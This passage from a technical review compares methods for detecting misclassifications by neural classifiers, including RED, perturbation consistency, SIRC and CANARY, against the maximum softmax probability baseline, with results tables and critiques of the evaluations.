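The variance can help with such inputs, since it is low only when both the input and the outputs resemble training examples. The researchers added random inputs to the test sets of all 125 data sets in their study and used the variance to pick them out. By average precision, it was significantly better than MSP on 101 data sets and significantly worse on 9. They also simulated attacks, using training inputs with negligible changes that the classifier gets wrong. The variance was better on 122 data sets and worse on none, but MSP could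 do no better than chance because every attack had the highest possible confidence. In a harder test, they mixed house numbers from SVHN with CIFAR-10 photographs, and the average precision in finding the house numbers was 0.863 for the variance and 0.830 for MSP. These tests don't measure how well the variance finds ordinary errors, for which RED uses only the corrected score.

### The tests on 125 data sets

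The main tests used 125 data sets from the UCI repository, a public archive of mostly small tables. The classifier was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. In each of ten runs per data set, the researchers drew a random 80% of the examples for training and used the rest for testing. They set aside a fifth of the training examples as validation data and stopped training the classifier when its validation loss no longer improved. RED learned from all the training examples, including the validation data, so it could also learn from the classifier's mistakes on examples the classifier had not been trained on.

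The seven detectors compared with RED were MSP, entropy, the Trust Score, ConfidNet, Introspection-Net, DNGO (a Bayesian linear regression on features learned by a neural network) and SVGP (the same kind of approximate Gaussian process that RED uses, without RED's additions). For each of the seven, the table gives the number of data sets on which RED was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse. The last column gives that detector's average rank by AP-Error among all eight. RED's average rank was 1.39.

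| Rival | AP-Error: better / same / worse | AUROC: better / same / worse | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87 / 35 / 0 | 61 / 60 / 1 | 2.93 |
| Entropy | 74 / 47 / 1 | 52 / 69 / 1 | 3.47 |
| Trust Score | 53 / 44 / 16 | 59 / 37 / 17 | 3.92 |
| Introspection-Net | 93 / 29 / 0 | 101 / 21 / 0 | 5.34 |
| ConfidNet | 100 / 22 / 0 | 109 / 13 / 0 | 6.13 |
| DNGO | 92 / 17 / 0 | 98 / 11 / 0 | 6.19 |
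| SVGP | 98 / 23 / 1 | 102 / 19 / 1 | 6.59 |

The counts against MSP add up to 122 because the classifier made no errors on the other three data sets. The Trust Score has 113 results because some classes had too few examples for it to compute distances.

MSP came second, ahead of every trained rival. ConfidNet was at a disadvantage here because the researchers gave it the raw inputs, whereas its developers had attached it to the classifier's penultimate-layer features. It therefore had to relearn from a small tabular dataset what the classifier already computed. On musk-2, a large chemical dataset, ConfidNet's AP-Error was 0.009, compared with 0.372 for MSP and 0.409 for RED.

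RED beat MSP more clearly on AP-Error than on AUROC, where it was significantly better on only half the data sets. AP-Error gives the most weight to the predictions with the lowest scores, so this difference suggests that RED mainly improved the ranking of the least confident predictions. That improvement would most help users who review only a few predictions.

The results for single data sets, from the appendix to the preprint by Qiu and Miikkulainen, show how much the gains varied. These are AP-Error values:

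| Data set | Examples | Classes | MSP | Trust Score | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| statlog-shuttle | 58,000 | 7 | 0.318 | 0.547 | 0.551 |
| monks-1 | 556 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.167 | 0.618 |
| nursery | 12,960 | 5 | 0.448 | 0.074 | 0.586 |
| hill-valley | 1,212 | 2 | 0.546 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| tic-tac-toe | 958 | 2 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| letter | 20,000 | 26 | 0.461 | 0.785 | 0.495 |
| adult | 48,842 | 2 | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.419 |
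| ringnorm | 7,400 | 2 | 0.344 | 0.275 | 0.348 |

On about half of the 122 data sets, RED gained less than 0.03 in AP-Error over MSP, but on a few it gained more than 0.15. Some of the large gains came on two-class problems, where entropy, margin and DOCTOR rank predictions in the same order as MSP. On monks-1, for example, MSP and entropy both had an AP-Error of 0.444, while RED had 0.618. RED can improve on MSP on these problems because it also uses the inputs.

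The Trust Score was far less consistent. It found every error on tic-tac-toe without a false alarm, and clearly beat RED on printed letters, handwritten digits and spoken vowels. But it was much worse than MSP on nursery and musk-2. It probably does best where nearest neighbours would predict the class better than the network. A user with spare labelled errors could test both detectors before choosing one.

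### What the regression and the base classifier contributed

To test whether the Gaussian process mattered, Qiu and Miikkulainen replaced it with a Bayesian linear regression and kept everything else, including the residuals. The full method was significantly better on 77 data sets by AP-Error and 88 by AUROC, and worse on none. A linear correction can only rise or fall steadily along each feature, so it can't lower the scores in one small region without changing those around it. The poor results of SVGP suggest that starting from the MSP matters at least as much as the choice of regression.

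RED was also tested on two kinds of classifier that average many predictions, Bayesian neural networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout. Compared with the MSP of the averaged output, RED had a better AP-Error on 102 data sets with Bayesian neural networks and 87 with dropout, and was never worse. Entropy was a stronger baseline for these classifiers. With dropout, RED had a better AP-Error than entropy on 54 data sets and showed no significant difference on 68. By AUROC, RED was better on 42 and worse on 6. For these classifiers, RED's advantage over the best score computed directly from the classifier's output was therefore smaller than its advantage over MSP.

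### How far to trust the counts

Qiu and Miikkulainen counted a difference as significant if either a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test reached the 5% level. If there were no real differences, using one test for 122 comparisons would produce about three false wins and three false losses, and accepting a result from either test would produce somewhat more. Both tests treat the ten runs as independent, although any two training sets from the same data share about 80% of their examples. These problems might explain a few of the wins, but not 87 wins and no losses.

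The choice among fits is a more serious problem. The likelihood can have several local maxima, so the result depends on where the search starts. According to the preprint's appendix, Qiu and Miikkulainen fitted RED from 20 random starting points in every run and reported the average of the three best fits "in terms of corresponding metrics". This seems to mean they chose the best fits separately for each metric, using test-set scores. MSP has no settings to choose, and the descriptions of the other competing methods include no such selection.

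This selection raises the result even if no fit is better than another. The three highest of 20 values from a normal distribution average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the AP-Error of the fits varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the reported figure would be about 0.03 too high, which is as large as the gain on a typical data set. The selection would also make losses against MSP rare, since RED would appear worse only if nearly all of its fits were worse.

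The appendix mentions statistics that could help a user choose a good fit without the test set, such as the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong training predictions. But the reported comparisons don't use them. In practice, a user would have to choose without the test set, and would probably get a smaller gain than the tables show.

The published paper refers to this appendix for its set-up, but the procedure may have changed between versions. In the main table, RED was better than MSP on 71 data sets by AP-Error and 47 by AUROC in the earlier version, and on 87 and 61 in the published one. MSP's results on each data set are the same in both versions' appendix tables, so evidently the classifiers and test sets were the same and only RED's results changed, with a new round of fitting adding 16 significant wins by AP-Error.

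### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The image tests used larger networks, each trained ten times. To keep the comparison fair, Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every trained detector the classifier's logits instead of the images. RED's input kernel therefore compared logits and its output kernel compared probabilities. Any gain had to come from reading the classifier's outputs better, without additional information from the images or internal features. The table shows average AP-Error:

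| Detector | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 0.499 | 0.525 | 0.734 |
| MSP | 0.471 | 0.488 | 0.718 |
| Entropy | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.730 |
| Trust Score | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.726 |
| ConfidNet | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.721 |
| Introspection-Net | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.697 |
| SVGP | 0.407 | 0.064 | 0.292 |

RED had the best result on all three, and both significance tests favoured it over every rival. Its gains over MSP were 0.028, 0.038 and 0.016. On CIFAR-100, entropy achieved nearly three quarters of RED's gain without an extra model, so the Gaussian process added only 0.005 beyond that. The Trust Score did much better than in the 2019 tests by Corbière and colleagues, ConfidNet's developers. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest this was because it measured distances between logits here instead of in a higher-dimensional feature space.

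In an earlier test with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, RED beat MSP by 0.055, twice the later average gain. ConfidNet also beat MSP in that test, by 0.042, but fell below it in the later one. Results from a single network can thus be misleading about both the size and the direction of a difference. The settings for RED were the same as in the UCI tests, so the caveat about choosing the best fits may apply here too.

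### Larger gains with few errors and accurate classifiers

Qiu and Miikkulainen report that RED's advantage over MSP was larger when the training set contained few misclassified examples and when the classifier was accurate. This would be valuable, because most learned detectors need many misclassified examples. Their evidence is two charts in which each dot shows the average result for one data set over ten runs.

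The first chart shows RED's relative gain in AP-Error over MSP against the number of misclassified training examples, which ranges from below one to more than a thousand. The second shows the same gain, and RED's own AP-Error, against test accuracy. The largest gains are for classifiers with few training errors and for those with high test accuracy. RED's own AP-Error is generally higher for less accurate classifiers, as expected, because the chance level of AP-Error rises with the error rate.

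The Gaussian process explains only part of this. With few errors to learn from, most corrections should be close to zero, so RED should do no worse than MSP, but its gain should also be small. A large gain would still be possible if the errors lay close together, for example in one rare class, because RED could then use a few known mistakes to find the others. The charts don't show whether the errors were grouped this way.

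Measuring gains in relative terms explains part of the pattern. AP-Error can't exceed 1, so there is more room for improvement where MSP scores low, as it tends to when errors are rare. On primary-tumor, a medical data set with many errors, MSP had an AP-Error of 0.783, so even a perfect detector could improve on it by only 28%. On statlog-shuttle, MSP had 0.318, and a perfect detector would have improved on it by 214%. RED's 73% gain there was the largest of all, but it was also large in absolute terms, at 0.233, so the use of relative gains doesn't explain the whole pattern.

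Small test sets add a lot of noise. Of the 125 data sets, 77 had fewer than 1,000 examples, which left fewer than 200 for testing. If a test set contains a single error, AP-Error is one divided by that error's rank when predictions are sorted from least to most confident, so moving the error from second place to first doubles the score from 0.5 to 1. The smallest data set has ten examples, two of them for testing, and if one of those two predictions is wrong, 0.5 and 1 are the only possible scores. With so few errors, the results of the 20 fits can differ widely by chance. If the researchers chose the best three fits by test score, that choice would inflate the results most where errors were fewest, which would produce the trend in the charts.

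The number of errors, the size of the data set and the accuracy of the classifier also change together from dot to dot. Ten misclassified training examples could come from a classifier that is 90% accurate on 100 examples or 99.9% accurate on 10,000. The second case has far more correct predictions and a much larger test set. Separating these influences would require holding the classifier and the test set fixed while removing known errors from RED's training data step by step. The charts compare different problems, so they can't show how the gain on one problem would change if its errors became rarer.

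Individual data sets don't all follow the trend either. On ringnorm and the chess-endings set chess-krvkp, the weakest detectors had AP-Error values of 0.027 and 0.037. Those values should be close to the error rate, so the classifiers were evidently accurate, yet RED gained only 0.004 and 0.008 over MSP. On hill-valley, where errors were common, it gained 0.111. The finding is at best a tendency across data sets and gives little guidance on what to expect from a particular classifier.

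### When there are no errors to learn from

RED fails completely when the classifier makes no mistakes on the training and validation data. Every target is then 1 and every residual is positive or zero, so the Gaussian process can learn how much to raise a score but has no examples of scores it should lower. Qiu and Miikkulainen call this RED's main limitation and suggest reserving some data with at least one misclassified example for training RED.

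Some dots in the first chart are close to this limit. For some data sets, the average number of misclassified training examples was below one, so some of the ten runs had none. RED could not have learned from mistakes in those runs, so any gain in them came from something else. One reserved error would make training possible, but RED could learn about at most one region of the inputs from it.

The only published tests of RED appear to come from its developers. Two papers from late 2026 studied other ways of adding a signal to the classifier's confidence. Gogulapati found that adding a feature distance to confidence and entropy made error detection worse. Shin and Kim report that most feature-based detectors add nothing to MSP, but they propose one that does.

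## When does a second signal tell more than confidence does?

A signal can predict errors and still add no information beyond the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions with an MSP of 0.6, of which 600 are right, and 1,000 with an MSP of 0.9, of which 900 are right. A slight blur changes the predicted label for half of the predictions at 0.6 and a tenth of those at 0.9, regardless of whether they were right. Of the predictions that change, 35% are errors, compared with 21% of those that don't. The blur test therefore finds errors better than chance, but it doesn't help a user who already knows the MSP, because at each MSP value the predictions that change are wrong just as often as the rest.

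### The redundancy condition

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh proved more generally that if a second signal is independent of correctness among predictions with the same logits, no detector that uses both the logits and the signal can have a higher AUROC than the best detector that uses the logits alone.

Suppose that 80% of the predictions with a particular set of logits are right. If the signal is independent of correctness given the logits, 80% of them are right at every value of the signal. The best possible detector ranks predictions by their chance of being right, since no other ranking catches more errors at the same false alarm rate. The signal does not change this chance, so it cannot improve the best ranking.

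MSP may not be the best detector that can be built from the logits, because in a real classifier two sets of logits can have the same MSP but different error rates. A second signal could then beat MSP just by recovering information that MSP discards, and a better formula for the logits would do as well. Beating MSP therefore doesn't prove that a signal contains information the logits lack.

### Do predictions that survive small changes deserve more trust?

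Kalita and Singh used the theorem to study perturbation consistency, the idea that a prediction is more reliable if it stays the same when the image changes slightly. They altered each image in six ways: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a light blur, and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six copies that keep the original label. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in MSP.

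A label can change only if the alteration moves the logits far enough to close the margin. With logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the margin is 1. The smallest movement that brings "dog" level with "cat" lowers the cat logit by 0.5 and raises the dog logit by 0.5, and its length is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} = 0.71$. In general, if an alteration moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$ and changes the label, then

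$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The margin can be computed from the original image alone, so label stability can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions tend to move differently from those of correct predictions with the same starting margin. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 test runs into ten groups by margin. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated correct from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, and label stability reached 0.535, both close to chance.

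The same inequality can guarantee that an image's label is stable without requiring altered copies of that image. The researchers measured how far the six alterations moved the logits of 1,000 unlabelled images, then certified any new image whose margin was too large for nearly all of those movements to overcome. They set the risk of certifying an image whose label then changes to at most 5%. The rule certified 23% of images, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of these and 82.6% of the rest. The rule guarantees only that the label is stable. The high accuracy comes from the large margins, which any user could read off directly. The share certified varied widely, from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

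### The results of 201 evaluations

The comparison with MSP covered five groups of classifiers, with three random seeds for each combination of network and data set. A frozen network keeps the features it learned on ImageNet and gets only a new last layer. The mixed group has 13 networks of this kind, including some from the other groups. Each ensemble averages five last layers trained on the same features, and its MSP comes from the averaged output. The table gives average AUROC on undistorted images:

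| Classifiers | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed group of 13 networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score was worse than MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, it was 0.057 lower, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073. It was lower for all 16 combinations of these networks and data sets, and beat MSP in only nine of the other 153 evaluations. Changing the balance between its two parts made no difference, and stronger alterations made it worse. On the CIFAR-10 networks, its AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest.

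Consistency also helped little with confident errors. Each evaluation had about 600 predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, of which about 15 were wrong. On these predictions, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508 and the consistency score had 0.692, while the margin reached 0.773 without any altered copies. Checking consistency requires running the network seven times, on the original and six altered copies. Including the time to make the copies, this took 8 to 15 times as long as computing MSP.

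A classifier can be wrong for reasons that small changes to the image don't affect. Kalita and Singh produced such errors by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the changes.

### Why averaging worked better than agreement

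One method based on altered copies, test-time augmentation, did beat MSP. It runs the classifier on several versions of an image, here mirrored or shifted by up to two pixels, and averages the outputs. On the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP.

Averaging the probabilities keeps information that counting matching labels discards. Suppose every copy of one photograph gets a probability of about 0.95 for "cat" and every copy of another gets about 0.55. Label stability is 1 for both photographs because all the labels agree, but the average shows that the classifier is much less sure of the second one. If the original photograph got 0.90 because of a lucky crop and its copies get about 0.55, the average also corrects most of that overestimate. Kalita and Singh explain the result by saying that averaging improves the estimate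 of the class probabilities, while agreement adds only a noisier measurement of the same thing.

The gain is consistent with the redundancy theorem, under which an average could beat MSP even if the altered copies contained no new information. But the copies may have contained some. The earlier test within groups of equal margin measured only how far the logits moved, whereas an average also depends on whether they moved towards or away from the predicted class. In the mixed group, whose networks had frozen features, averaging had no advantage over MSP, and both had an AUROC of 0.865.

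### Noise and deliberate attacks

Consistency becomes useful when the logits themselves are corrupted. The researchers tested the same 14 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of distortion to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. Over all distortions together, MSP was still slightly ahead of the consistency score, at 0.835 against 0.828. But under the four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

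Noise left these classifiers' average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring removes part of the noise, so if it changes the predicted label, the noise probably caused the original prediction. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878 under noise, compared with 0.753 for the margin. In the theorem's terms, the signal is no longer redundant, because correct and wrong predictions with the same logits now respond differently to blurring.

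Combining consistency with confidence was harder, because the right combination depends on the distortion. Kalita and Singh fitted models on labelled images and measured how much AUROC they gained under noise by adding the consistency measures to the confidence scores:

| Images used for fitting | Gain in AUROC under noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| All other distortions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
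| Undistorted images | 0.009 |
| Distortions other than noise | 0.002 |

A user without labelled noisy images therefore gains almost nothing from a fitted combination. The blur score needs no fitting, so a user who knows that a camera produces noisy images could still use it alone. But the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin on blurred images, so the user has to know which problem to expect.

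Confidence is even less reliable under deliberate attacks. The attack used here was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels within a fixed limit to push the classifier away from the true label. With changes of at most 2/255 of the pixel range, the consistency score separated original from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made the classifier very confident in its wrong labels. On a mixture of original and attacked images, the consistency score was also better at detecting errors, at 0.87 against 0.32 for MSP.

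An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by also making the attacked image stable under the six alterations. In one test of this, with a limit of 4/255, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction, down from 98%. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind, so a better one might avoid this trade-off.

### How adding a signal can make detection worse

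The redundancy condition applies to the best possible detector, which could always ignore a useless signal. A real detector has to learn how to combine its signals and may do so poorly. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine MSP, entropy and the distance between an image's penultimate-layer features and the average features of the predicted class. Adding the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop, but all results came from one trained network.

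Most of the harm was among the predictions the system trusted most. When the system accepted half of the 10,000 test images, errors among them rose from 8 to 34. When it accepted 90%, errors rose only from 282 to 286. Gogulapati suggests, without having tested it, that the scale of MSP caused this. Most predictions have an MSP very close to 1, so a noisy distance added on a larger scale can easily reorder them. The regression also minimised the log-loss, not the number of wrongly ordered pairs. Fitted to data with 76 errors, it produced error probabilities that were slightly better calibrated than before but ranked predictions worse.

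SIRC limits this harm by using a second signal only where its value is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed it for systems that meet unknown classes as well as ordinary errors. With MSP as the main score and $s$ as the second one, the combined confidence is

$$C = -(1-\text{MSP})\left(1+e^{-b(s-a)}\right).$$

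SIRC sets $a$ three standard deviations below the mean of $s$ on known classes, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. For a prediction with an MSP of 0.9, the doubt $1-\text{MSP}$ is 0.1. If $s$ is at its mean, SIRC multiplies the doubt by 1.05, so the ranking stays almost the same. If $s$ is three standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 2. At five, it is 8.4, which raises the doubt to 0.84.

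Xia and Bouganis chose two scores to combine with MSP that they did not expect to help find ordinary errors. One was the sum of the absolute feature values, and the other was the size of the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation. On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, both were slightly worse than chance at finding ordinary errors. But when SIRC combined MSP with the latter score, the average AUROC for separating unknown-class images from correct predictions rose from 0.910 to 0.926 over nine collections of such images. SIRC reduced performance on ordinary errors by less than 0.002.

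### How CANARY measures whether an image is typical

CANARY, which Shin and Kim also published in October 2026, uses a second signal meant to find misclassifications. It needs no training of the network and works as follows:

1. It collects the penultimate features of the training images that the classifier got right.
2. Principal component analysis finds the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and CANARY removes them. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, this leaves a residual of 256 numbers for each image.
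3. For a new image, CANARY measures the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correct training examples of the predicted class.
4. It converts this distance to a percentile $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. It does the same for MSP to get $s_m$, again with higher values for more trustworthy predictions.
5. It combines the two percentiles with one weight $w$:

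$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r.$$

Shin and Kim chose the weight that gave the best AUROC on undistorted validation images, repeatedly fitting it on one half and testing it on the other. The weights ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Suppose two predictions have the same MSP percentile, 0.30, but the first has a distance percentile of 0.60 and the second 0.02. With a weight of 0.95, CANARY scores the second image, which is less typical, as if its MSP percentile were 0.25 instead of 0.30, and with a weight of 0.70, as if it were 0.07.

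The percentiles spread out the many MSP values close to 1, which may help to avoid the problem that Gogulapati suspected. CANARY does not measure how close the image is to other classes, which the Trust Score does and MSP already reflects, and it does not assume Gaussian features, unlike the Mahalanobis distance. Shin and Kim found that this assumption fits some networks and not others. Used alone, per-class Gaussians and the nearest-neighbour distance had similar AUROCs on ViT-B/16 (0.748 and 0.747), but on the Swin-B transformer the Gaussians had a lower AUROC than the distance (0.740 and 0.760).

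### What remains after combination with MSP

Shin and Kim arrived at this design through a factorial experiment that varied, in combination, how to compute the residual, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with its predicted class or the whole training set, to measure the effect of each choice. On ViT-B/16, comparing the image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 points, where a point is 0.01. The choice of distance measure changed it by 1.5 points, and how the residual was computed changed it by 2.1.

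After combination with MSP, the better distance's 5.6-point advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. Most of that advantage came from information about how well the classes separate, which MSP already had. A detector's AUROC when used alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add in combination. The remaining difference still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers. There, adding the comparison with the predicted class improved on MSP alone for every network, while adding the comparison with the whole training set made results worse for ViT-B/16.

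The experiment gives less support to another part of the explanation. Shin and Kim argue that a feature distance avoids redundancy only if it leaves out the main directions, because those contain the class information. But when they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, CANARY's average AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On Swin-B, where CANARY gained 0.0079 over MSP, keeping every direction changed the result by less than 0.001. Shin and Kim say the combination with MSP absorbs the redundant part anyway. If so, removing the main directions is mostly a way to save storage, and the useful step is the comparison with correct examples of the predicted class.

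### Small gains on almost every test

The main tests paired five ImageNet networks with the 77 shifted test sets on which DOCTOR and the energy score lost to MSP, for 385 combinations. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of them by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002. No other detector tested was as consistent. The version of SIRC that uses the feature residual matched or beat MSP in 289 combinations by e-AURC and in 215 by AUROC, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.039.

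The 385 results are far from independent. For each network, 75 of the 77 test sets are distorted versions of the same photographs, and the same weight applies to all of them. A weight of 0.95 also keeps the ranking close to MSP's, which limits both possible gains and losses. SIRC sets its parameters without labelled errors, whereas CANARY tuned its weight on 50,000 labelled validation images, of which ViT-B/16 misclassified about 7,750.

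The average gains in AUROC were small, ranging from 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 to 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4. In 1,000 random pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction from EfficientNet-B4, CANARY would rank about 159 in the wrong order and MSP about 168. The largest gain was on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, where CANARY raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-B4 from 0.813 to 0.841. On ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects, the gains ranged from zero to 0.017.

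fDBD, which measures how close an image is to the boundaries between classes, outperformed CANARY on some kinds of shift. On ImageNet-R, it had a higher AUROC on all five networks. For ConvNeXt-B it reached 0.868, compared with 0.852 for CANARY and 0.837 for MSP. fDBD also had the best average on distorted CIFAR-100 images for both networks tested. But on the ImageNet tests, its AUROC matched or beat that of MSP in only 40 of 385 combinations and fell as much as 0.066 below it. CANARY suits a user who can't predict the shift and wants to avoid such losses. It also takes much less computation than running the classifier on altered copies of an image. One extra query took about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the stored examples for ViT-B/16 took up 0.6 GB.

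### The headroom law

Shin and Kim found that CANARY gained more where MSP ranked predictions less well on undistorted validation images. They call this the headroom law, since a weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement. The table covers the nine ImageNet networks they studied, with the average gain over the 77 shifted test sets:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP, undistorted | Weight of MSP | Gain under shift (points) |
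|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| ViT-B/16, alternative fine-tune | 85.1% | 0.865 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2 | 83.8% | 0.874 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16 | 81.4% | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| ViT-B/16, main fine-tune | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
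| ViT-L/16 | 85.8% | 0.884 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The rank correlation is −0.97, so a user could get a rough idea of the gain before deployment from labelled validation images alone. The gain does not follow accuracy, which RED's developers linked to larger gains. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-L/16 are equally accurate, but CANARY gained more than four times as much on ConvNeXt-B.

The two versions of ViT-B/16 are the most informative comparison. They share the same architecture and initial training on a larger image collection, but were fine-tuned differently. CANARY gained 0.42 points on the version where MSP ranked less well and 0.08 on the other. On ObjectNet, the gains were 1.04 points and about zero. The version with the larger gain was also more accurate, so poor accuracy can't explain the difference.

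Shin and Kim conclude that the quality of MSP drives the gain. Two networks are too few to establish this, and fine-tuning them differently changes their internal features as well as their confidence. The quality of the second signal may matter too. Shin and Kim report the distance's AUROC on its own for seven ImageNet networks. The three with the largest gains had the highest AUROCs, from 0.758 to 0.771, while the other four ranged from 0.722 to 0.752.

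Results on CIFAR-100 make both explanations less certain. For a ResNet-18, MSP had an AUROC of 0.875 on undistorted images, almost the same as for the ImageNet ResNet-50, but CANARY gained 0.45 points under shift, compared with 0.12 for the ResNet-50. The distance alone was hardly better than chance on the CIFAR-100 networks, at 0.55 to 0.57, so a strong second signal can't explain the larger gain either. The headroom law is an empirical pattern across nine networks on one set of classes. Shin and Kim acknowledge that they have not derived it and that its form may differ elsewhere.

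Even where MSP ranks poorly, CANARY misses some kinds of error. If a photograph of a fox produces features typical of a cat, the classifier may label it "cat" with high confidence, and its distance to the correct cat examples will be small, so both signals support the wrong label. Shin and Kim suggest adding another kind of information, such as the distance to the class boundaries or a check on the image itself, but they have not tested whether this would detect such errors without making CANARY less consistent.

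## Do broad comparisons find gains over the baseline?

ConfidNet, RED and CANARY were each tested by their own developers, who chose the networks, data and rival methods. Researchers who weren't promoting a detector have run broader comparisons, which show whether a detector's gains hold up on problems its developers didn't choose.

### The 2022 benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues ran the broadest one in 2022 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2023. They trained classifiers on six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house numbers in SVHN, the tissue images in CAMELYON-17, photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes (BREEDS). They then tested the detectors on four kinds of data:

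- new images like those used for training;
- known classes in an unfamiliar form, such as breeds missing from the training data, which they call subclass shift;
- CIFAR images with 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths;
- images from new classes, some closely related to the known ones and some not.

The test on new classes left out errors on known classes, so a detector only had to separate images of new classes from correct predictions.

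The methods compared with MSP included entropy, the maximum logit, ConfidNet, the abstention score of Deep Gamblers, an extra confidence output that DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018, and Monte Carlo dropout. For Monte Carlo dropout, Jaeger and colleagues averaged the softmax outputs of 50 random passes through each network and used the highest average probability as the confidence score.

Their main score was AURC, where lower is better. The table gives some of their results for convolutional networks, in thousandths:

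| Test | MSP | Dropout, averaged MSP | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
| iWildCam, subclass shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 |
| BREEDS, subclass shift | 175 | 173 | 176 | 185 |
| CAMELYON-17 | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| CAMELYON-17, subclass shift | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
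| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat MSP across a realistic range of failures. On known classes, plain MSP or its dropout version was the best detector or close to it in nearly every test. ConfidNet did about as well as MSP on several datasets, but its AURC on iWildCam was more than twice MSP's.

The comparison treated the baseline fairly. The researchers computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers to avoid rounding ties and checked that their versions of the rival methods reproduced the published results.

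### Where other methods won

"MSP was best overall" leaves room for several exceptions:

- On CAMELYON-17, ConfidNet halved the AURC of MSP on ordinary test images and was also slightly better under subclass shift. The Deep Gamblers score did even better on ordinary images but much worse under the shift. Results on this collection varied widely between training runs.
- On images from new classes unrelated to the known ones, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance did best. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on TinyImageNet, the maximum logit had an AURC of 0.270 and MSP 0.321.
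- Training with the Deep Gamblers loss, then using dropout and the averaged MSP as the score, gave the best result on ordinary test images in three of the six collections. On CAMELYON-17 under subclass shift, the same combination had an AURC of 0.273, almost twice that of plain MSP.

The result for dropout also depended on the network. With convolutional networks, dropout had a better AURC than plain MSP in 11 of the 12 tests on known classes. With vision transformers, it helped on ordinary images from five of the six collections, but made AURC worse under all four subclass shifts and on distorted CIFAR-10 images. The next table, again in thousandths, compares it with plain MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on the transformers:

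| Test | MSP | Dropout, averaged MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 86.1 | 113 | 188 |
| BREEDS | 1.89 | 1.54 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, subclass shift | 105 | 108 | 159 |
| CAMELYON-17, subclass shift | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 240 | 219 |
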